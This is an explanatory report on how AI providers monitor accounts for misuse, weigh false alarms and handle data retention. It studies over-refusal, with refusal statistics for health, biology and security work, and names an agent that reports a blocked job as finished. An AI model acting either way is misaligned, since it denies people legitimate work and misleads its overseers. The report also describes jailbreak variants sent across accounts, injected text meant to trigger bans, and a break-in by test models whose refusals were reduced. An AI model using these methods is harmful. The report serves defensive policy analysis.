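| After a refusal | Tries again, then gives up | Moves on to other work | Another account sends the next variant |
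| Goal | A film villain's speech about a bomb | Detailed laboratory methods | Detailed instructions for a weapon |
| Duration | One evening | Flags on most working days for a year | Three hours so far |
| Account details | One old personal account | A university account | All opened that morning, on one network |

The student's behaviour fits curiosity. The student sent several near-identical prompts and showed some persistence, but both are common among harmless users, and the attempts stopped. The student may still have broken a rule, because OpenAI's usage policies cover attempts to circumvent its safeguards. The refusals were enough, and at most the provider might add a warning.

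The biologist has far more flags than the student, but the flags probably come from the job, as with the microbiologists in the earlier calculation. The biologist also isn't rewording refused questions or hiding. The subject is still dangerous enough to justify checking the laboratory and having a specialist read a few of the conversations. After that, the provider could offer the biologist approved access, which would spare them both a year of false alarms.

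If forty accounts are opened on the same morning from the same network and all try the same jailbreak, they may belong to one attacker, but they could also belong to students in an AI safety workshop. The workshop would explain all three similarities, so the provider shouldn't count each one as separate evidence of an attack.

The accounts' later behaviour helps to separate the two explanations. Students working from one handout would repeat one another's prompts and stop when the lesson ended. A single attacker would have little reason to repeat a failed prompt, and would start asking new questions once a variant worked. In the table, each refusal leads to a new variant from another account, which points to an attacker. This justifies limiting all forty accounts while a person reviews them together. Banning them permanently would need more, such as evidence that the same person had paid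 for them all.

### Choosing a response without being sure

A provider usually has to act before it knows which explanation is right. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to an attacker, *B* the harm that a response would prevent in that case, and *C* the harm it would do to an innocent user. The response is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

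The table applies this rule with made-up values. Each row shows what a response adds to the one above it:

| Response | Extra harm prevented | Extra cost to an innocent user | Worth adding if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checks on answers | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Suspension during a review | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Permanent ban | 100 | 900 | 90% |

With these values, an account with a 2% chance of belonging to an attacker would get closer checks but no suspension. If a suspension prevented ten times as much harm, it would be justified when that chance was above about 5%. A provider can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence about biological weapons than about fake reviews. A permanent ban needs strong evidence because it protects little more than a suspension does and greatly harms an innocent user.

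A warning takes little effort and can help distinguish curiosity from an attack. Most curious people would probably stop, so someone who carries on after a clear warning is more likely to have a serious purpose. But a warning also alerts an attacker, as a visible block does. When Anthropic suspects that accounts form a network, it tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning the accounts one by one.

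It can also require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This gives honest users a chance to clear themselves, but only if they have suitable documents and are willing to share them.

Human reviewers can consider context that an automatic score leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or decide the user has broken the rules. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones.

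### OpenAI's rules for other companies' users

Many people use a model through another company's app, so OpenAI may receive requests from thousands of people under a single customer account. To tell them apart, it asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a label that stays the same for each end user.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making each user's safety identifier by hashing their username or email address. Hashing turns text into a string of characters that is always the same for the same text and is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can count one person's flags without receiving their address. For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead. Safety identifiers are optional and don't carry over automatically from one OpenAI API to another.

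Someone who signs up with a new email address gets a new hash and starts with a clean record. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. It also suggests requiring users to log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

The penalties depend on the subject. For GPT-5 and suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, OpenAI lists several steps:

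- It may hold back a user's answer while it runs more checks. If the answer fails them, the user sees none of it.
- If a customer organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
- If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.
- If OpenAI is highly confident that one end user has broken the rules, it blocks that person's safety identifier completely.

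OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a mistaken block lasts as long as the person keeps the same identifier. In the table of made-up values, a permanent ban required 90% certainty. Being unable to reverse a mistake is a good reason to set the threshold at least that high.

The rules for suspected cyberattacks are more lenient. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access and says the system may sometimes flag legitimate security research. If the developer uses safety identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without them, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI can also block individual requests from customers with zero data retention, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

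This gives developers a strong reason to use the identifiers, since one abusive user could otherwise get their product shut down. It also means an innocent user's access can depend on whether the product's developer added an optional line of code.

### Verified access for professionals

Providers can avoid some of these mistakes by vetting professionals before they trigger an alarm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this for cybersecurity. For most users, the model would automatically block risky requests, such as those asking for code that shows how to exploit a vulnerability. Approved researchers could log in and make such requests, but the developer would still monitor their use of the model.

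OpenAI now runs a programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, with two levels named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. Red requires a separate approval, and proof of identity is not enough to get it. These limits reduce the damage a thief can do with an approved account. OpenAI has a separate programme for the life sciences.

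Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology from two cases in which researchers used Claude to study toxins. The work could have led to painkillers or to poisons. The classifier let most of it through by design, because it was built to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical subjects, and the company now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

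The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and at least one was affiliated with a credible institution. Checking their identities and employers would have confirmed this without showing what the employers planned to do with the results. The provider would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and a country's reputation could count heavily against an honest scientist there.

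Anthropic reports that attackers have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access schemes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards against biological misuse, found that customer verification is inconsistent among cloud providers and that there is no binding verification system for access to models.

### Appeals and safe harbour

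A user whom the provider has wrongly banned can appeal. OpenAI reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions, and a customer who loses access under its cybersecurity rules can ask for it back before the seven-day period ends. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the first half of 2026:

| Outcome | Accounts or appeals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% of bans |
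| Successful appeals | 42,000 | 10.6% of appeals, 0.4% of bans |

We can't tell from these figures how often Anthropic bans the wrong person. If it corrected every mistaken ban, there were 42,000. If bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as appeals succeeded, there were about 1.2 million. The second estimate is probably far too high, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But some innocent users will have given up or opened another account instead of appealing. The bans also cover every kind of violation, so the error rate for suspected jailbreakers could be quite different.

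Appeals don't help researchers who avoid a test because they fear losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that this risk may deter many researchers, since they also need the accounts for other work. Companies said they supported independent research but did not explain clearly when it would break their rules. Enforcement was often lax, but researchers could not rely on that. Some preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account.

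In the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who test a system in good faith. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. HackerOne says that companies that adopt it will treat the research as authorised and not take legal action over it. According to CyberScoop, the scheme builds on a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of not seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research.

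A monitoring system can still close a researcher's account even if the provider has promised not to sue. To prevent this, the provider also has to know which tests it has authorised. Bug bounties can help, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public one for safety problems and misuse that would not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). But researchers who want to publish independently may be unwilling to join a company's programme, so they also need a way to register a test without giving the company control over the results.

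A record of legitimate research does not prove good intentions. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. A safe harbour is therefore easier to justify if it covers a particular test, with agreed limits and a duty to report the results, than if it exempts a trusted person from all monitoring.

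## What do false alarms cost?

Even a detector that is rarely wrong flags mostly harmless conversations, because so few conversations are attacks. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. If its detector has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 95 ÷ 10,095, or about 0.9%. At five minutes per flagged conversation, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all.

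For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000. It is usually easier to run a second check on the flagged conversations, as in a cascade. Suppose the second check has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
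| Both checks | About 90 | About 10 | About 100 | 47% |

The second check keeps about 9,900 harmless conversations from being blocked, but it lets through about five more attacks, which almost doubles the number missed. It is worth having unless one missed attack does more harm than about 2,100 wrong blocks. That clearly makes it worth having for spam, but for biological weapons a provider might reasonably block on the first check alone.

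The 47% precision estimate is probably too high. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are those that looked most like attacks, so it may well flag more than 1% of them. If it flagged 10%, precision would be about 8%.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens plans for genome writing, and reports that it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the true rate is below about 1%. The plans followed fixed templates, and outside the test set the developers found two false refusals caused by phrasing. To demonstrate a rate as low as one in 105,000, a provider would need about 315,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

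### How small errors add up

If two filters each block 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block up to 1%. The total is lower if they block some of the same requests, but overlap between classifiers also weakens the protection against attacks.

The chance of at least one wrong block also grows with use. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a wrong block, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being wrongly blocked at least once. At the same rate per step, an AI agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task has an 18% chance. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step can make the agent's whole task fail.

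These calculations treat every message as equally likely to trigger a false alarm, but false alarms fall mostly on certain people. If one user in 100 had 10% of their messages blocked and nobody else had any blocked, the average would still be 0.1%. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, seems to have been one of these heavily affected users. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Famulare reported that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model at the start of essentially every Claude Code session, including one that contained only the word "hello!".

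### Why published rates are hard to compare

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. That same week, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues typed 500 common health questions into Fable 5, each in a new chat, and 48.6% led to a switch (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026).

Both figures can be correct, because Anthropic counted sessions on every subject, while the researchers counted single questions on a subject full of biological terms. If a session has twenty messages, each with the same independent chance of a switch, a rate of 5% per session is only about 0.26% per message.

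| System | Published rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.38 percentage points | Refusals added to those the model already made |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers, December 2025 | 0.05% | Share of real traffic that the classifiers flagged |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with a switch to a weaker model |
| Fable 5 at launch, tested by Adiniaev and colleagues | 48.6% | Health questions switched before an answer began |

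The first two rates are similar but may not be comparable. The rate from Sharma and colleagues excludes requests that the model had already refused, whereas the newer rate may include them. The newer rate may also include real attacks, so it is not strictly a false-positive rate.

False alarm rates also depend on the test prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several defences on ordinary requests and on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and found consistently more needless refusals on XSTest. One defence refused more than half of the XSTest prompts when used with Google's Gemma. Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary prompts and 1,000 alarming-looking ones from OR-Bench. A filter that flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the others would have a combined rate of 11.5%, which would be a poor guide to its performance on either set.

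### Patients, biologists and security staff

In the health study, the wording of a question seemed to strongly affect whether Fable 5 switched models. It switched for 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and 21 of the 22 containing "survive", but for only one of the 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" but switched when the question was about low blood pressure.

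The researchers did not record whether the weaker model then answered, so many of these users may still have got help. Fable 5 also broke off 21 answers partway through. Adiniaev and colleagues consider this more worrying, because a patient may read the alarming part of an answer but not the qualification that would have followed.

They also put the 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined to answer 95. Only 25 of these were among the 243 that Fable 5 had switched. If the questions were all harmless, as they appear to be, a patient turned away by one company's safeguards could often have got an answer from the other company's model.

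If the 85% reduction Anthropic reported for its August biology classifier applied equally to this study's questions, the share of questions switched would fall from 48.6% to about 7%. The classifier helped professional biologists much less. Anthropic said the model still switched for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

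Wintermute and colleagues tested other models on work of this kind, giving AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, similar to work on antivenom, was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task was a neutrally worded request for help producing a protein, and only the attached file showed that the protein was a toxin.

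The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only another 4%.

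The filters look worse in this comparison than they would in ordinary use, because the routine tasks contained many alarming terms and the hazardous ones avoided them. But combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the systems differed mainly in how readily they refused tasks, and much less in how well they told hazardous tasks from routine ones.

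*BioTIER* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and it found that a model can refuse dangerous questions more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. Its harmless questions cover biology broadly, while Wintermute and colleagues chose research close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous work.

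Security staff have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live computer systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses) and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading logs.

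When the students said they had permission, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Yet in the hackers' logs that Cisco published in 2026, attackers often got help by making similar claims. The models in the student study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so current rates could be quite different.

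A false alarm can hinder the response to a real attack, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an AI agent, but commercial safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

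### Ordinary programming

Anthropic acknowledged that its July 2026 classifier caused more false alarms in routine programming, but gave no rate. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many users thought the model itself had become worse. An outside test then showed that the model had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

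Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives some idea of how much false alarms lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened, though paddo points out that none of the tasks were about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may explain part of the difference.

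Anthropic has since reduced these interruptions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If both cyber reductions measured the same thing, about 16% of the original cyber blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4).

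Part of the first reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, but it is still not allowed to write code to exploit them. The number of blocks can therefore fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Some customers had already begun to look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The engineer behind ./techtipsy, whose complaint appeared in November, after both reductions, turned to the open-weight GLM 5.3, which confirmed the security problem and helped to fix it. These are individual accounts, but they show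 that a block may send honest work to a model with fewer safeguards.

### A blocked message and a closed account

A user who is wrongly blocked can often reword the question or use the weaker model's answer. A wrong suspension stops all of the user's work with the model, possibly for as long as an appeal takes. If a wrong block wastes two minutes and a wrong suspension wastes two working days, blocking 10,000 innocent people once would waste about 330 hours, while suspending them all would waste 160,000.

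A provider can therefore block a message on weaker evidence than it needs to close an account. The table continues the earlier example, with each conversation on a separate account. It adds a human reviewer who, like the second check, has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| Evidence | Attackers | Innocent users | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 95 | About 10,000 | Run the second check |
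| Both checks | About 90 | About 100 | Block the message and ask a person to review it |
| Both checks and a human review | About 86 | About 1 | Suspend the account |

Waiting for the review before suspending anyone saves about 99 innocent users from suspension. It also lets about four more attackers keep their accounts, but their flagged messages remain blocked.

A provider may block messages about the most dangerous subjects on much weaker evidence, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Using the broad classifier gave people outside biology earlier access to the model, but biologists faced most of the false alarms.

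Even one blocked message can be serious. Campbell and colleagues warn that while a person can reword a refused request, an AI agent defending a network may simply fail. It might report the job as finished and leave the system exposed. A provider can reduce this risk by making every block visible to the software and to the person in charge.

Hidden interventions are worse for honest users, who can't work around or report a false alarm they don't know about. At launch, Fable 5 gave some AI developers deliberately weaker answers, which Anthropic estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised after complaints and made these interventions visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

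### When an attacker sets off the alarm

Attackers can also try to make a defence block innocent users. Text they plant in a web page or file could set off Fable's classifiers and interrupt an honest user's work. The risk is greater if flags count against an account, because someone with a stolen API key could get the key's owner suspended.

Switching to a weaker model may create a further risk. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against simulated attacks, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack came through a fallback model's answer, and none came through Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the safeguards send the requests that look most dangerous to the fallback model. They were also meant to intervene in these tests, since the tasks involved cyberattacks. But an honest user whose request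 triggers a false alarm gets the same fallback model, which may be easier to attack.

To limit these risks, a provider can record whether a flag came from the user's own words or from outside material, and give flags from outside material little weight when it judges the account. Human review before any suspension also makes it harder for an attacker to get someone else banned.

### Do honest users pay while criminals go free?

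The Hugging Face break-in seems to support the complaint that safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers, since the attacking agent followed no usage policy. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 too, so blocking the analysis delayed the defenders without denying criminals anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, carried out the break-in. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and had reduced their refusals for the test. The incident also shows what leading models can do with weaker safeguards, which is a strong argument for safeguards. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

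*Know your scientist*, a paper on access to biological AI tools, argues that some inconvenience is necessary because no system can deter misuse without some restrictions. Researchers already need approval for laboratory work and grants, so one more application would add little, and banks check every customer's identity without halting payments. This argument is persuasive for a virologist at a university, but less so for an engineer with a small product and an urgent security problem. Approval may not solve the problem either, since paddo quotes a participant in Anthropic's programme for security professionals who still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks.

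Safeguards keep more from criminals when the guarded model is far more capable than open-weight models. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Attackers would gain a lot from this ability, but defenders also lose the most when a provider withholds an ability that other models lack. Anthropic partly addresses this with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan business customers' code and report flaws without giving the customers unrestricted use of the model.

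## How much user data does this monitoring need?

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, and how much depends on the layer. Refusal training and the system prompt need no record of what a user has typed. An input or output classifier can check the text and then discard it. Only account monitoring has to keep some data. A system that stores nothing cannot detect behaviour over time, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

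### What a provider could keep

| What the provider keeps | What it allows | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Rereading old conversations together, checking flags and deciding appeals | Everything the user wrote |
| Embeddings | Finding similar requests, even from different accounts | The subject, and often much of the wording |
| A score and category for each message | Adding up flags by subject | Which dangerous subjects the user seemed to ask about, and when |
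| A count of flags or a running total | Noticing that an account keeps setting off the classifier | How suspicious the account looks |

A provider that deletes users' text but keeps the embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing that text, may protect very little of their privacy. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into words, and it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

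A running total reveals much less, because the provider can delete each message as soon as it has updated the number.

But a reviewer who has only the total can't check such an alarm afterwards, because five different attempts look the same as one manuscript pasted five times. The provider also can't rescore old messages with a better classifier. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor needs the text too, because a language model reads suspicious requests side by side in the last step.

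Providers also have to decide how long to keep the data. In the earlier calculation, a prober set off the alarm after about 70 messages on average. That would take a week at ten messages a day but 35 days at two a day, so a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would often miss the slower prober. An attempt to build a weapon, which Anthropic expects to involve weeks or months of queries, could also last longer than the 30-day record. To deal with this, a provider could delete the text after a month but keep the scores for longer.

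### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until June 2026, business customers with zero data retention could use Anthropic's best public models without the company storing their prompts or outputs. On June 9, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

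Anthropic's first reason for storing user data for a month was to detect a jailbreak method that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Its second was to detect espionage and extortion campaigns, which its classifiers can do only by looking across many requests. The first reason doesn't justify a month of storage, since a program can send hundreds of variations in minutes and a day's records would expose it. The second is much stronger, because a campaign can last for weeks and each step can look like ordinary work.

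Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many businesses still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That claim is probably too strong, since the GDPR does not forbid suppliers from storing data for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*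 says only that such storage is "awkward to sign off". Customers told Anthropic that if a new company held their data, they would have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts.

In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that requiring data retention carried "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Axios quotes the report in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

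### OpenAI's alternative

About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same problem as Anthropic, and lists repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts among the risks that checking single interactions can miss. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of a person who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

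OpenAI's solution was to leave the records with the customer. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, describes how it works:

1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
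3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. If automated review finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert.

Storing only flagged and sampled exchanges keeps most honest conversations out of storage. Suppose OpenAI sampled 1% of unflagged messages (a made-up rate). With the flag rates from the earlier example, 200 messages from a prober would leave about 12 records, while 200 from an ordinary user would leave about two. However, an attacker whose messages rarely trigger the classifier would also leave few records.

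"Zero data retention" therefore now means that the provider retains nothing. The customer may well hold a month of encrypted conversations it did not have before, and Convective points out that its own privacy policy then has to cover them.

The Wall Street Journal, according to The Next Web, saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

### Anthropic changes course

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and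 send any flags straight to the customer.

Anthropic doesn't charge customers for keeping their Claude logs in their own cloud, but they pay their cloud company for the storage. They also have to investigate the alerts themselves, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated companies.

Less than three weeks after calling data retention essential, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. Anthropic could reasonably think that a large bank is unlikely to run an espionage campaign, but it accepted a gap in its monitoring for these customers, and critics can fairly ask how essential the rule was.

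The public beta followed in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls the alert a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. The 30-day rule still applies to organisations with zero data retention unless Anthropic has approved them for the new system.

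### Who holds what

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells access | The customer, for zero-retention accounts | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer can add its own | The customer, if it chooses this option |
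| Who sees a flag | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity | The customer |
| Who acts on it | Anthropic | OpenAI can restrict access, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer |
| What can be checked from outside | Eligible customers can get logs of who opened their data | Customers can inspect their storage, and OpenAI has published its design | Customers can inspect their storage and keep their own access logs |

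Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case content and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI with a new system that gives the customer both the content and the alert.

Pogorelec reports that Amazon runs the safeguards for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google runs them on its own platform, and all the data stays inside the cloud company's systems. Customers on these platforms therefore have to trust the cloud company as well as Anthropic's design.

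Separate storage may also make some campaigns harder to detect. An attacker using keys stolen from five companies would leave about a fifth of the evidence with each. The automated systems could link this activity only if they were allowed to compare records across companies, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether they are.

### Can anyone check these promises?

OpenAI has published the technical white paper it promised for September, and its data-control rules for developers now refer to the paper's Appendix A. The company began introducing the system on September 22. Anthropic also referred customers to a white paper about its 30-day rule.

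A white paper lets outsiders look for flaws in a design, but it doesn't prove that the provider's computers work that way. A customer can confirm that the encrypted records are in its own storage, and its access log can show when the provider's software opened them, but not what the software did next. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks verifying it is the hard part.

One technical answer is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone who knows the approved program's fingerprint can then check that the computer is running only that program. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes combining this with encryption so that safety checks don't require employees to have routine access to the data. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates and appeals among the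 unsolved problems. Each update changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to check the new version before customers can trust it.

An alert can also contain too little to be useful. A related OpenAI system warns customers when an AI agent may have done something its user did not intend. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, the first notice contains only an alert number, which the customer uses to look up the details. These include a general type, such as a possible unintended data transfer, but OpenAI leaves the description empty for zero-retention requests, so the customer has to find the explanation in its own records.

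### When the customer is the attacker

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's stolen API key, the bank will want to know and can cancel the key at once. A company can also deal with a rogue employee better than Anthropic can, since it knows what the employee is supposed to be doing.

Warning the company works badly when the company itself is misusing the model. A criminal group registered as a business would be warned whenever its pattern became visible and could then change its method. One business customer reportedly committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and it would have been very unlikely to report itself.

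Providers have some protection against this. Only eligible organisations get these arrangements, which should keep out most criminals, and classifiers that judge each request separately can still block dangerous answers. Neither measure detects a patient attacker inside an approved company if each of their requests looks harmless on its own.

OpenAI can also act on an alert's category and severity without reading the conversation. But the label "cyberattack, high severity" could apply to a security-testing firm as well as a criminal one. The firm can clear itself by sharing its records. A bank might be legally unable to share its records, so a refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A criminal could also share a misleading selection. In both cases, OpenAI would have to decide with less evidence than it has about an ordinary user.

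OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, a measure it calls Safety Retention. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer who is misusing the models can stop before retention begins. The measure could interrupt an attack but would rarely show what had happened before the notice. Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards describes no similar power.

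Both companies have to protect honest customers' secrets while investigating misuse, without knowing in advance which customers are honest. OpenAI's arrangement seems the better compromise for severe risks, because the provider at least learns that an alert exists. Anthropic's gives more protection to a law firm whose clients would object to the provider learning even that.

### People with ordinary accounts

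None of these arrangements covers someone with a personal account. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not affect its consumer plans, because the company already kept those conversations.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers personal accounts, says the company may monitor any content users submit in order to prevent misuse. ChatGPT normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. It also deletes temporary chats within 30 days. If OpenAI bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its rules, it may keep the data longer, and the policy sets no maximum.

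Under its 2025 consumer rules, Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged it as a violation, and could keep the safety scores for up to seven. Deleting the text before the scores reduces what a leak would reveal, but it can also leave a user with a suspicious record after the conversation that could explain it is gone.

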